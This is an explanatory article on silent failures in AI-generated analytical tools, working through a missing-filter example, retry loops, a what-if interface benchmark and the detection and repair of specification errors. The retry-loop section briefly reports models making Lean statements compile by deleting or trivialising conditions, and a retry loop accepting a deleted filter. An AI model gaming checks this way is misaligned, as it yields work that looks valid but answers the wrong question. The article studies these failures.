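# Silent failures in AI-generated analytical tools

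## How a working tool can answer the wrong question

Analytical tools turn data into something a person can read and act on. They include charts, database queries, optimization models that recommend a plan, factory simulations, and what-if interfaces, where moving a slider changes a predicted figure. Building one used to take an analyst or a programmer. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write these tools from plain-language questions, often for people who do not read code.

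A person types a question, a model writes either code or a specification, software uses it to process the data, and a screen shows the result. In direct generation, the model writes the tool's code in one pass, without separately stating what the code should compute. A specification is a structured text, often in JSON (a common format of labelled fields), that states what the tool should compute or show. A compiler then builds the tool from the specification. Here, "compiler" means fixed software that turns the same specification into the same tool every time. A labelled field that holds one analytical decision is called a named property.

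A question's analytical intent is the analysis it calls for. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides the intent of what-if questions into six components. The scope is the subset of the data to analyze. The outcome variable is the quantity under study, and the perturbation is the change to the inputs. Constraints are limits on any recommended solution. The objective is what the analysis should minimize, maximize or bring to a target. The last component is the type of analysis, such as a search for the inputs that reach a target. Many questions need only some of these components.

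A tool fails visibly when it crashes, displays nothing or reports an error. It fails silently when it runs and displays normally but carries out a different analysis from the one the person asked for. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a test of model-written scripts for construction safety, shows the risk on a building site, where a worker who runs a script with a wrong safety limit gets no error message. In data analysis, *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to wrong choices of data source, scope or statistical definition, which need not interrupt the program.

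### One missing filter, five passed checks

Suppose a company has a log of 100 transactional emails (receipts, password resets) and 900 promotional ones. Recipients opened 60 of the transactional emails and 180 of the promotional ones. A manager asks for the open rate of transactional emails, which is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The model writes a tool that leaves out the filter on email type, so the tool divides all 240 opened emails by all 1,000 emails and draws a normal-looking bar at 24%.

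The numbers are invented, but Gathani and colleagues show an interface with the same fault. The question was about transactional emails, but the model's specification left out that restriction, so the interface computed opening rates over the full dataset.

Most automatic checks on such a tool are execution checks, which test only whether the output parses, runs or displays, not what it means. A syntax check tests whether the code follows the grammar of the programming language, and both "average of opened" and "average of opened where type is transactional" do. A check on column names tests whether the names in the code exist in the dataset. The faulty tool passes because it uses only the column `opened`, which exists. Leaving out the filter makes the tool more likely to pass this check, because the code has one fewer name to get wrong.

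The tool then runs without an error, because dividing 240 by 1,000 is valid arithmetic. It also passes a display check, which looks for an empty or broken page, because the page has a chart with a title and axes. Someone may also check whether the value is plausible, and 24% passes because an opening rate has to lie between 0 and 100%. A manager who mostly sees promotional mail, which has an opening rate of 20%, may find 24% easier to believe than the correct 60%.

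None of the five checks compares the tool with the question. Suppose the manager had asked for the opening rate of all emails. The same code would have drawn the same bar and passed the same checks, and it would have been correct. Passing the checks therefore cannot show which question the tool answers. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) makes a similar distinction for database queries. It lists "executable" and "schema-valid" (every table and column exists) as requirements separate from the requirement that the operations preserve the computation the user intended. Only the last of these has to be checked against the user's request.

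### Three kinds of fault

The 24% bar could have come about in more than one way, and the remedy depends on which.

The model may have chosen the wrong analysis by treating the question as one about emails in general and writing code to answer that. Ambiguous wording makes this mistake more likely. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) took a bike-rental dataset where the task was to predict the column `count`, renamed that column `val_1`, added a decoy called `val_2`, and asked for a prediction of "value". The right response is to ask which column is meant. Across 51 tasks edited in this way, the five agents they tested in May 2026 (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5) often built a working model that predicted the wrong column, and never flagged the ambiguity when they did.

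The model can also choose the right analysis and implement it wrongly. The chart is titled "Transactional emails" and the code contains a filter, but the code still averages all 1,000 rows. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a shopping application. When a customer enters a promotional code, the program multiplies the total by 0.8 and displays "Discount applied!", but it neither saves nor shows the new total.

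A tool can work perfectly and still leave its user with an unsupported conclusion. Suppose the chart correctly shows that 60% of transactional emails and 20% of promotional ones were opened. The manager concludes that formatting promotions like receipts would triple their opening rate. The log doesn't support this, since people may open receipts because they have just paid for something. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge this limit in their own method: a valid record of the computation does not certify that the data are complete, fair or appropriate for a decision. Gathani and colleagues leave causal analyses out of their benchmark, so an interface can match every component of intent they score without showing what an intervention would do.

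A statement of intent is most useful for catching a wrongly chosen analysis. If the tool comes with a specification, the manager can compare its scope with the question before looking at any chart. A wrong scope is easier to catch than a missing one. Scope is optional in the specification language that Gathani and colleagues use, so when it is left out, the manager has to notice that it is missing.

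The statement helps against a wrong implementation only if the tool is built from it or checked against it. A compiler can build the tool from the specification, but a bug in the compiler would then recur in every tool it builds. Vir and colleagues instead check the tool against the user's statement. The user selects elements on the page to state that clicking "Apply" must change both the displayed and the stored total, and fixed software traces through the code to check whether the value reaches both. This method caught all 30 faults that they planted in four applications written by Claude Code, with no false alarms. However, their specification language could fully express only 11 of 23 naturally occurring faults that they had found earlier in generated applications.

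A statement of intent does little to prevent a conclusion that the analysis cannot support. It may show that the tool only compares averages, but the manager has to know from elsewhere that comparing averages is not enough.

### Why retrying gives no signal

When code crashes, the model can use the error message to fix it, and current products take advantage of this. The documentation of OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, which lets a model write and run Python, describes a model that keeps rewriting failing code until it succeeds, which here means that the code runs. The email tool runs the first time, so this rewriting never starts.

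Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*. Let *p* be the program, *S* the software that runs it, and *e* = *S*(*p*) everything observable about the run. The feedback *z* returned to the model is the error trace if *e* contains a failure, and empty otherwise. Because *z* depends only on *e* and not on the question *p* was meant to answer, a program that drops a filter but runs without failure produces empty feedback, and the model has nothing to correct against.

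*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. The model wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, three times under each condition. In the conditions discussed below, it always had a description of the dataset. Some runs allowed one attempt, and others allowed up to three, with the model receiving either error messages or the original request again.

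| Condition (90 runs each) | Correct | Ran but wrong | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46 | 23 | 21 |
| Up to three attempts, with error messages | 69 | 21 | 0 |
| Up to three attempts, no messages | 69 | 18 | 3 |

Retrying removed almost all the visible failures, 15 of which came simply from importing a forbidden module, but it barely changed the number of silent failures. The error messages added no correct answers beyond those gained from the extra attempts, though with 30 questions a modest effect could have been missed. Of the 21 silent failures in the middle row, only six had wrong filters or values. The other 15 had the wrong unit or the wrong shape of output.

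A retry loop can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose the email log stores the type as 1 or 2, and the first program looks for the word "transactional". It finds no rows, divides by zero and crashes. The correct fix is to look up which number means transactional. Deleting the filter also stops the crash, and the loop accepts either fix. *Sage* (2026) describes this behaviour in a stricter setting, where models translate mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean. When the only requirement is that the statement compiles, models often make it compile by deleting or trivializing its conditions.

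Generating a tool several times and trusting the majority answer is a weak way to detect a misread question. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared the wrong patches that coding agents wrote on repeated runs of the same task and found them nearly identical, which suggests that the agents misread the task the same way each time rather than making random errors. Vaccarino and colleagues found the same stability in October 2026 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalized 500 logic problems three times each. The answers disagreed on only seven problems. If five generated email tools all show 24%, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that 24% is correct.

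The other substitute is to have the model review its own work. The model then rereads the question, but with the same tendencies that produced the mistake. On logic problems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Vaccarino and colleagues found that self-review flagged every wrong formalization but also 90.6% of the correct ones, so the flags barely helped tell them apart. Across all their tests, which also included the open models Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B, repairs after self-review broke 11.8% of the formalizations that had been correct. Self-review did raise accuracy on constraint problems, where many first attempts had crashed and error messages could help. The fixed rules they propose instead broke only 1.3%, but the researchers acknowledge that these rules have nothing to diagnose when a program omits part of the problem and runs without errors.

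### Behavioural tests and references

Detecting a silent failure requires outside information about what a correct tool would do. Software testers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, sorts oracles by the evidence behind their verdicts. An execution check shows only that the tool didn't crash or produce malformed output. Behavioural tests and references provide more evidence.

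A behavioural test changes an input and checks that the output responds as it would in any correct tool. For example, a tester could delete the 900 promotional emails from the log and run the email tool again. A correct tool would show 60% both times, but the faulty one jumps from 24% to 60%, which reveals the fault even if the tester doesn't know the right figure. Testers call this method metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the paper that introduced it, recommends it for programs already in use as well as those still being tested, because it doesn't depend on a known answer.

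The tester did need to know from the question that promotional emails are irrelevant. A test that applies to any tool, such as shuffling the rows and checking that the figure stays the same, would not have caught the missing filter. Passing the promotional-email test is also only weak evidence that a tool is correct. A tool that selects transactional emails correctly but counts clicks instead of opens would also give the same figure after the promotional emails were removed. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) notes that the method cannot by itself prove an output correct, and that thorough coverage takes a large number of such tests, which subject experts have to devise.

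A reference is an independently made answer, model or statement of intent used to judge the tool. For the email question, it could be a colleague's hand count, a second program, or the written line "transactional emails only". Independence matters because, as Vir and colleagues point out, tests that a model derives from the tool's own code tend to record what the code does. Such tests would set 24% as the expected result. For the same reason, Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed program above a consensus among several programs from one model.

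A faulty tool can match a reference answer by chance. If recipients had opened 540 of the 900 promotional emails, the unfiltered rate would also have been 60%, and the tool would have matched the hand count until the next mailing. Dutta and Moharir therefore recommend checking the recorded computation along with the answer.

References also contain mistakes. Vaccarino and colleagues found that the text contradicted the reference solution in half of the 6,172 problems in one family of Planetarium, a public collection of planning problems. In Necula's first experiment, the scoring program marked correct rankings as wrong because it required a label that the instructions to the model did not mention. When the experiment was rerun with complete instructions, the share of correct answers in the condition with error messages rose from 53.3% to 76.7%.

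## What-if interfaces written directly as code

Gathani and colleagues documented several faulty what-if tools, including the email interface with the missing filter. They also had three language models write what-if tools directly as code and counted the silent failures.

### What a what-if interface computes

What-if analysis uses a predictive model trained on past data to estimate how an outcome would change if some inputs were different. The model *m* takes inputs *x*, such as prices, advertising and the number of products a customer holds, and predicts an outcome *m*(*x*), such as next week's sales.

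Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs from *x* to *x*′ and compares *m*(*x*′) with *m*(*x*). For example, a manager might use it to estimate how a 10% price cut would affect sales. In goal seeking, the manager names a desired outcome and the software searches for inputs that produce it, often with limits on which inputs may change and by how much. Importance analysis ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to the prediction.

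*PRAXA* (Gathani, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 134 research papers on interactive data analysis and presents a grammar that breaks what-if analyses into reusable parts. Sensitivity analysis of the inputs appeared in 49% of the papers, importance analysis in 19% and goal seeking in 17%. In one goal-seeking tool, a loan applicant limits the loan to between $25,000 and $40,000, and the software looks for the inputs with the highest predicted chance of approval.

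Many people who ask what-if questions are not analysts. *What-if Analysis for Business Users* (Gathani, Liu et al., 2022), a study of 22 managers in marketing, sales, product and operations, found that they do many of these analyses themselves with rudimentary tools. Spreadsheets and business dashboards make this laborious because the user has to create the controls for each scenario and link them to formulas by hand.

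### The benchmark and its reference answers

Gathani and colleagues assembled 405 questions to score interfaces that language models write. The questions span 11 types of analysis and five public datasets, which cover bank customers who leave, email campaigns, advertising and sales, responses to a marketing campaign, and Spotify's finances. In the examples below, "churn" is the share of customers who leave the bank.

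| Family | Types in the benchmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Four: one new value or a range of values, each for all the data or for a subset | What would churn be with half as many complaints? |
| Goal seeking | Five: with or without constraints, each for all the data or for a subset, plus a search for the most similar case with a different prediction | What salary level brings churn below 20%? |
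| Importance | Two: for all the data or for a subset | Which factors best predict churn among German customers? |

The researchers adapted 181 of the questions by hand from earlier research. GPT-4o, one of the three models in the experiment, drafted the other 224, which the researchers then filtered.

The reference for each question records the question's intent using the six components introduced earlier. Two annotators wrote these references independently and disagreed on 179 of the 405 questions, or 44.2%. They settled 160 by discussion and left the other 19 to a third person.

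Most of the disagreements came from the wording of the questions, not from careless annotation. Annotators often differed over whether a question concerned a subset or the full dataset, or whether it called for one new value or a range. One question asked how the probability of leaving varies between customers with one product and customers with three. Answering it could mean comparing two existing groups, or predicting what would happen if the same customers changed the number of products they hold.

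A question counts as disputed if even one component differs, so the 44.2% can arise even when people agree on most components. If disagreements on the six components were independent, two people who agreed 91% of the time on each would still disagree somewhere on about 44% of questions. Small error rates on each component would add up in the same way for a generated tool, since it has to get every component right.

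The disagreement also sets a human baseline. When the two annotators read a question differently, at most one can match the final reference, so on average an annotator's first reading missed the reference on at least 22% of the questions. Some of the models' mismatches will be readings that a careful person also had. For 119 questions, the annotators' label for the type of analysis conflicted with the models' majority vote, and on review the annotators accepted the models' label for 17 of them.

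Some references also go beyond the wording of the question. One question asked about weeks with "high promotional activity", which the reference defines as the weeks with the highest sales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead selected the weeks with the most advertising impressions (the number of times an ad was shown), which is arguably the more literal reading. A label in the interface defined the weeks by total promotional impressions and gave the exact threshold, so a user who read it could have objected. Gathani and colleagues nonetheless count this as a silent change of scope that a user could not detect from the interface.

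In another case, the question was what levels of two inputs would bring the response rate of customers with PhDs to 85%. GPT-5 wrote code that varied the two inputs and reported where the predicted rate crossed 85%. The reference objective is to maximize the response rate, and the researchers classify GPT-5's approach as neglect of the objective. But the question was how to reach 85%, and the inputs that maximize the rate may be quite different.

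The "correct" intent is therefore partly a convention among the annotators. The benchmark still detects a real risk, because a tool that silently picks one of two readings can mislead a user who meant the other. But its mismatch rates measure how often interfaces differ from the agreed reading, and some users would have accepted interfaces that it marks as wrong.

### How often the generated code failed

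The experiment used 150 of the questions, drawn at random in proportion to the datasets and types of analysis. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 150. For each question, the model received the text of the question and the names and data types of the columns. It had to return a single Python script that would train a random forest (a standard predictive model) and produce a web page with controls, a linked chart and a live prediction.

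The researchers wanted to test understanding of the question rather than skill at avoiding technical faults, so they tried the prompt on separate pilot questions and added instructions to prevent faults such as clashing quotation marks and charts that fail to load their data. They froze the prompt once the pilot runs were free of these faults.

Visible failures were still common. In the results, published in autumn 2026, between 17.3% and 44.7% of the interfaces (26 to 67 out of 150) failed to display, depending on the model. Of those that did display, between 35.5% and 81.9% did not match the reference intent.

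No model had more than 124 of its 150 interfaces display, or more than 64.5% of the displayed ones match, so at most 80 of any model's interfaces (53%) did both. All three models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail.

Another language model acted as the judge. It received the code, its output and the reference, and marked each of the six components as a match, a mismatch or not applicable. One of the researchers scored 40 interfaces by hand without seeing the judge's marks, and agreed with it on 216 of 240 judgments (90%). Agreement was 100% for the outcome variable and 97.5% for scope, but only 80% for the objective. Because both used the same references, this check shows that the judge applied them fairly well but doesn't test whether they were right.

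Gathani and colleagues single out objectives and constraints as components that direct generation tends to lose. Any rate for a component depends on how many questions the judge considered it applicable to:

| Component | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 78 | 80 | 85 |
| Outcome variable | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Perturbation | 123 | 131 | 126 |
| Constraints | 46 | 55 | 43 |
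| Objective | 102 | 131 | 80 |
| Type of analysis | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Each row should contain the same number three times, because the models answered the same questions and the scoring rules allow "not applicable" only when the reference has no such component. The judge must have applied this rule inconsistently, most of all for the objective, where GPT-4o's count is 51 questions higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

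A gap of that size can change a result. Suppose the judge found 40 wrong objectives among Claude's 80 applicable questions, a rate of 50%. If the other 51 questions also had objectives, the rate would be anywhere from 31%, if Claude got them all right, to 69%, if it got them all wrong. Ranking the models by their objective rates would therefore mean little. The constraint counts are closer together but small, so a constraint rate near 50% has a margin of error of 13 to 15 percentage points from sampling alone.

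The component rates also include interfaces that never displayed, because the judge could still read their code. They measure how often the models misread a component, whether or not the mistake reached a user. Only the range from 35.5% to 81.9% measures silent failures.

### The $950,000 sales target

In the main worked example, which uses the advertising dataset, the question was how a division could reach sales of $950,000, subject to a condition on affiliate impressions (ads shown on partner sites). The directly generated interface displayed in full, with a message that the target could not be reached. The highest predicted sales it found were $933,027. An interface that the researchers compiled from a specification of the same question predicted sales of $1,253,612.

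Gathani and colleagues trace the difference to two decisions in the generated code. First, the code applied the scope, which was the condition on affiliate impressions, only when it calculated the baseline from which the search starts. It trained the random forest on all the division's data, whereas the compiler removes the rows outside the scope before training. Second, the code searched a coarse grid, trying only a few widely spaced values of each input.

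The coarse grid matters because a random forest's predictions change in jumps. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses thresholds on the inputs to sort past records into groups, and predicts the average outcome of the group that a new case falls into. *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for scikit-learn, the library that the scripts used, explains that a tree's predictions are piecewise constant, meaning that they stay flat and then jump at a threshold.

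A search with wide gaps can miss one of the flat stretches. Suppose a forest predicts sales of $900,000 below 40,000 email impressions, $960,000 between 40,000 and 48,000, and $930,000 above that. A search that tries 0, 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 impressions finds a maximum of $930,000 and misses the range that meets the $950,000 target. Finer grids quickly require much more computation, since even five values for each of six inputs give 15,625 combinations. A coarse search can show only that none of the combinations it tried reached the target, but the interface presented this as proof that no combination could.

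The message probably conflicted with the division's records. A random forest's prediction is an average of past outcomes, so it can't exceed the highest outcome in the training data. If the compiled interface also used a random forest, as the experiment's matched set-up suggests, at least one past record within the scope had sales of $1,253,612 or more. The manager could have found it by sorting the records by sales.

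The $1,253,612 result is still not correct, because it overshoots the target by 32%, while the directly generated interface fell short by 1.8%. For a manager who wants a budget that yields about $950,000, the larger figure shows only that the model can predict sales above the target. The two interfaces differed in both training data and search, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap of about $320,000. Running a finer search on the forest trained on all the data would separate the two effects.

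The coarse search is a fault on any reading of the question. The choice of training data is harder to call an error. Galhotra, Gilad and colleagues (2022), in *HypeR*, a system for what-if questions about databases, deliberately separate the rows a question is about from the rows a model learns from. One of their questions asks how a 10% price increase would affect the ratings of Asus laptops. The condition "Asus laptops" selects the products whose prices change and whose ratings count in the answer. The system estimates the relation between price and rating from the whole database, on the assumption that this relation is the same for every row. In their notation:

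Pr<sub>*D*,*U*</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *B* = *b*, *C* = *c*) = Pr<sub>*D*</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *B* = *f*(*b*), *C* = *c*)

Here *D* is the database and *U* is the hypothetical change. The input *B* changes from *b* to *f*(*b*), *Y* is the outcome, and *C* stands for other attributes with values *c*. The left side is the probability of an outcome after the change. The right side is a pattern in the existing data, which the system can estimate from every row of *D*.

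The equation holds only if *C* accounts for whatever influences both the input and the outcome. If the division advertises more before holidays, when sales rise anyway, a model that omits holidays will attribute the holiday increase to advertising. Filtering the data by affiliate impressions does not fix this, so both sales figures are predictions from past patterns, not estimates of what more advertising would achieve.

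Filtering before training cannot be a general rule either. The running example in the *PRAXA* grammar is the question of whether one particular person would get a loan if their capital gain rose from $3,411 to $20,000. Its scope is a single row, so a compiler that filtered to that scope before training would leave the model one example to learn from. Less extreme filters cause a milder version of the same problem, because small variations in the data can produce a completely different decision tree, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

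There are also good reasons to filter. Email advertising may work differently in weeks with few affiliate ads, and a forest trained on every week may average over the difference. It can learn the difference only if affiliate impressions are among its inputs and the data contain enough weeks of each kind. The researchers could find out which choice predicts better by holding back some of the weeks within the scope and comparing how well the two forests predict sales in those weeks.

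The affiliate condition can be read as scope, which selects the past weeks to analyze, or as a constraint, which limits the plan the tool may recommend and gives no reason to exclude any past week from training. Gathani and colleagues treat it as scope in this example, but elsewhere in the same paper they treat a limit of 15,000 affiliate impressions per week as a constraint.

Training on all the division's data is thus a defensible modelling choice, but the manager needed to be told about it because the interface combined a baseline from one set of weeks with a model trained on another.

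### Why objectives and constraints go missing

According to Gathani and colleagues, objectives and constraints get lost because code can run without them. A script can train a model, draw a chart and respond to a slider without specifying what the user wants to maximize or which limits a plan must stay within, so a language model can leave these out without causing an error.

One question asked how to keep bank customers from leaving without infeasible changes, such as drastically raising a customer's age. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both wrote code that put no limit on changes to age or tenure (how long a person had been a customer). The reference allows changes of up to five years in age and three in tenure. The annotators supplied those numbers, but any reasonable limits would have satisfied the question.

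If the account is right, filters that set the scope should go missing in the same way, because a script also runs without them. The email interface lost its filter entirely, although in that case the model had left it out of a specification, and the sales interface applied its filter to only one step. In the question about promotional activity, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a complete filter and labelled it on the page, so the freedom to omit a filter does not explain that disagreement about meaning.

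The account is harder to apply to the outcome variable, because code cannot train a predictive model without naming the column to predict. In one question, the task was to find the optimal settings of several spending categories, given limits on income and catalogue purchases. GPT-5 chose the reference outcome, the customer's response to the marketing campaign, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 maximized total spending. Gathani and colleagues argue that nothing in direct generation forces a model to commit to the variable it optimizes, but code that maximizes total spending has committed to one. A simpler explanation is that the question doesn't specify which outcome to optimize, and total spending is a natural guess in a question about spending.

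The reference specifications may also contain objectives that the questions lack. In one example, the question is what would happen to churn if customers with one product had two and complaints were halved, but the specification records the objective as minimizing churn. Code that shows the new churn rate answers the question completely without minimizing anything. If the judge marked such code as a mismatch, it counted as missing an objective that the user had not asked for.

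The table of applicable questions suggests that this could have happened often. If the 11 types were equally common, the five goal-seeking types would account for about 68 of the 150 questions. The judge scored an objective on 80 to 131 of the 150, so it must have included many questions from the other families. Agreement with the human scorer was also lowest for the objective, so the evidence for the account is weaker here than for constraints.

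The researchers' second evaluation, in which models wrote a specification before any code existed, also suggests that the account is incomplete. The specification language has a labelled field for the objective, but models still misread objectives, substituted scopes and dropped constraints. Requiring a model to state an objective does not ensure that it states the right one. The freedom to leave things out explains missing limits and filters better than it explains wrong choices. A more direct test would still have the model write code directly, but with the objective and limits listed in a comment at the top of the script. If the account is right, the model should then omit fewer of them, while misreadings such as the one about promotional activity should stay about as common.

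## Finding and repairing a wrong property

In a second evaluation, Gathani and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each write specifications for all 405 benchmark questions in PSL, a JSON-based language with named properties such as `scope`, `objective` and `constraints`. Of the 1,215 specifications, 578 did not match the reference. The researchers sorted the mistakes into nine categories, then tested whether the models could detect the mistakes and whether they could fix them once a person had named the category. The results appeared in 2026, and newer models have since replaced all three.

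### Detecting that something is wrong

In the detection test, a model received a question, a description of the dataset, the rules of PSL and a specification it had written. The task was to determine whether the specification contained any error. Three people labelled the same specifications, and their majority vote was the reference.

The paper gives the models' accuracy as 64.06%. It also gives 64.06% as the share of specifications that the models flagged as wrong, against 44.43% for the people. The counts printed with these figures support none of the three percentages:

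| | People: wrong | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong | 145 | 87 |
| Model: correct | 70 | 103 |

The models and the people agreed on 248 of these 405 judgments, or 61.2%. The models flagged 57.3% and the people 53.1%, so the models flagged slightly too often. An earlier version of the paper also gives the accuracy as 61% in one passage. Three models judging 405 specifications each should produce 1,215 judgments, not 405.

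The paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each judge flagged at their usual rate but ignored the specification. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the counts above, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.573 × 0.531 + 0.427 × 0.469, or about 0.504. Kappa is then (0.612 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or 0.218, which matches the paper. The printed percentages would give a kappa of about 0.30, so the counts are probably right and the percentages wrong.

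Gathani and colleagues suggest using the models as screeners that catch most errors and leave the final decision to people. The counts make this look unpromising. A person who reviewed only the flagged specifications would read 57% of all specifications and find 67% of the errors, while a random 57% would contain about 57% of the errors. Of the 173 specifications the models did not flag, 70 were wrong.

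### Diagnosing which property is wrong

In the diagnosis test, the models had to identify which of the nine categories of error a specification contained. The test covered 420 specifications, 140 from each model, and each model again checked its own work. For every category, the prompt included a definition and two or three examples with and without the error. The paper reports agreement with people at a kappa of about 0.23 to 0.25, although its averages for individual models range from 0.216 for GPT-4o to 0.245 for GPT-5. The researchers conclude that models can detect an error but have difficulty identifying what it is.

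For each category, the paper gives a range of kappa and the midpoint of that range, and its averages are averages of these midpoints. In most categories, the range covers every value that the two flagging rates allow, so these kappas do not measure how often the models and the people flagged the same specifications. For structural and formatting errors, for example, people flagged 0.57% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.57%. Kappa would be 0.36 if Claude's flags included all of the people's flags, and just below zero if the two sets of flags had nothing in common. The paper reports this range and its midpoint, 0.174.

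Averaged over the nine categories, each model's range runs from about zero to an upper limit between 0.44 and 0.49, so the models may have diagnosed errors moderately well or hardly at all.

According to the paper, the models flagged errors at 3 to 23 times the human rate. Most of the excess came from errors that stop a specification from compiling, such as breaches of PSL's rules, which ordinary software can check. But in the five categories that lead to silent failures, the models flagged errors at between 0.67 and 1.5 times the human rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and category.

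### Repair with a named category

For the repair experiment, the researchers skipped automatic diagnosis. Human coders had already compared each wrong specification with the reference and named the category of error. The model that had written the specification then received a prompt with five parts:

1. the name of the error and a one-sentence description
2. a short instruction for fixing that kind of error
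3. two or three worked examples, each with a question, a faulty specification and a corrected one
4. a description of the dataset
5. the PSL schema, which lists the permitted properties and their format

The model repaired each specification after the person had diagnosed the error. For example, if a specification for the email question lacked its scope, the prompt would identify the kind of error and show how to correct similar ones, but the model would still have to infer from the question that the scope should be transactional emails. Two coders then compared each repaired specification with the reference.

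Repair reduced the number of wrong specifications from 578 to 238, or by 59%, and raised the share of correct specifications from 52.42% to 80.42%.

A breakdown by dataset in the same paper contradicts this result. It lists 82 wrong specifications after repair for the email dataset, 79 for the marketing campaign and at least 57 for each of the other three. These add up to at least 332, not 238, which would put correctness at 73% or less. The breakdown before repair fits the total of 578. The later figures may count individual errors, since one specification can contain several, but the paper labels them as specifications. Repair helped either way, but the discrepancy makes the 80.42% figure, and so the size of the gain, less certain.

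Repair worked much better on some errors than on others. Adding up the paper's counts for the three models gives:

| Error in the specification | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Change lacks the filter that selects its rows | 34 | 2 |
| Scope defined but not applied to the analysis | 29 | 4 |
| Unneeded input variables | 44 | 7 |
| `target` and `value` properties confused | 83 | 31 |
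| Wrong scope | 33 | 15 |
| Wrong type of analysis | 57 | 43 |

The models nearly always restored a missing filter, probably because the worked examples showed what to add and where. Telling a model that the type of analysis is wrong helps less, because it still has to reread the question, choose among ten other types and rewrite much of the specification. So naming the faulty property seems to help most when the model has left something out, and least when it has misunderstood the question.

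Some of the readings counted as errors were legitimate. Before repair, the coders labelled 13 interpretations as different from the reference but correct, and after repair they gave a similar label to ten of GPT-4o's scopes. No prompt can repair these, because the specification and the reference are different but acceptable answers to the question.

### Errors introduced by repair

Repair also created new errors. GPT-5 returned no output for 14 specifications, up from five in the original run, and GPT-4o gave the wrong name for the data file in six. These failures are easy to notice. Gathani and colleagues are more concerned about what they call cross-property substitution, in which one property replaces another. They found seven kinds, none of which had appeared before repair. Such substitutions were rare, with 12 cases in the detailed counts, ten from GPT-5 and two from GPT-4o, but the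 resulting specification can still compile into an interface that looks normal.

The paper's example asks what would happen if the bank's customers with one product had 30, with all other customers kept in the analysis. PSL can select the customers with one product in two ways. A `filter` inside the change modifies only the matching rows and keeps the others unchanged, while `scope` removes the other rows from the analysis. During repair, the model replaced the `filter` with a `scope`.

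Suppose half of the bank's customers have one product and a predicted churn of 30%, and the other half have a predicted churn of 10%. If more products would cut the first group's churn to 10%, the correct interface shows churn across the bank falling from 20% to 10%. The interface with the substituted scope shows a fall from 30% to 10%. That result is valid for the one-product customers alone, and a manager who didn't know the bank's overall churn could easily accept it as the result for the whole bank.

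The researchers suggest that these substitutions happen because the model edits neighbouring properties while repairing the wrong one. They propose, as one remedy, letting the model edit only the named field. Software would request a new value for that field, insert it and keep everything else unchanged. In the example, the model could then have corrected the filter but could not have moved the condition into `scope`. However, some errors affect several fields. For instance, changing a goal-seeking analysis into a sensitivity analysis means removing the target and adding a change to the inputs.

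Another proposed remedy is to have software check each block of the specification after a repair. It would check the block against the schema and against rules for combining properties, such as a rule that a scope must not enclose a filter. This would catch malformed or misplaced properties but not every substitution. For example, a scope limited to customers with one product is well formed and would be correct for a question about only those customers. Catching that substitution requires comparing the repaired specification with the question or with the version before repair. The researchers tested neither remedy.

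Their further claim that nobody could state such safeguards for free-form code is too strong. An editor can restrict a model to one function and show every line it changed, and FlowCheck, the checker by Vir and colleagues described earlier, tests ordinary generated code against a user's stated requirements. Named properties do make the safeguards simpler to write, because the software can already identify which part of the text holds the scope.

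### What the repair experiment leaves unproved

The coders knew which specifications were wrong because they had the references, whereas someone using such a tool at work has only the question. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can apply a correct diagnosis, but not how often a person would reach one.

The set-up also protected the 637 correct specifications, since only wrong ones went into repair. Using the models' own flags to choose what to repair would have missed about a third of the wrong specifications and sent nearly half of the correct ones to repair needlessly. With the same success rate, correctness would have reached about 71%, or less if the needless repairs broke correct specifications. A person would still have had to name the category each time.

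The experiment has no control group in which the models tried again without the diagnosis. For each repair, the model got a second attempt, learned that its first was wrong, and received a diagnosis with worked examples. A second attempt alone would have fixed some of the errors. In Necula's Eurostat experiment, fresh attempts improved results as much as attempts with error messages, though an error message contains much less information than a human diagnosis. To isolate the value of the diagnosis, the researchers could have given one group the original prompt again and told another only that its specification was wrong.

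The researchers also did not try to repair the interfaces that models had written directly as code. A person could attempt this by telling a model that its script trains on the wrong weeks or lacks a limit on customers' ages, and adding two or three worked examples, although the researchers argue that such code offers "no property to correct, only code to rewrite". Without that comparison, the rise to 80.42% does not show that a specification is easier to repair than code. It plausibly is easier, because a reviewer has less text to read and can more easily see what changed.

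### Self-correcting loops

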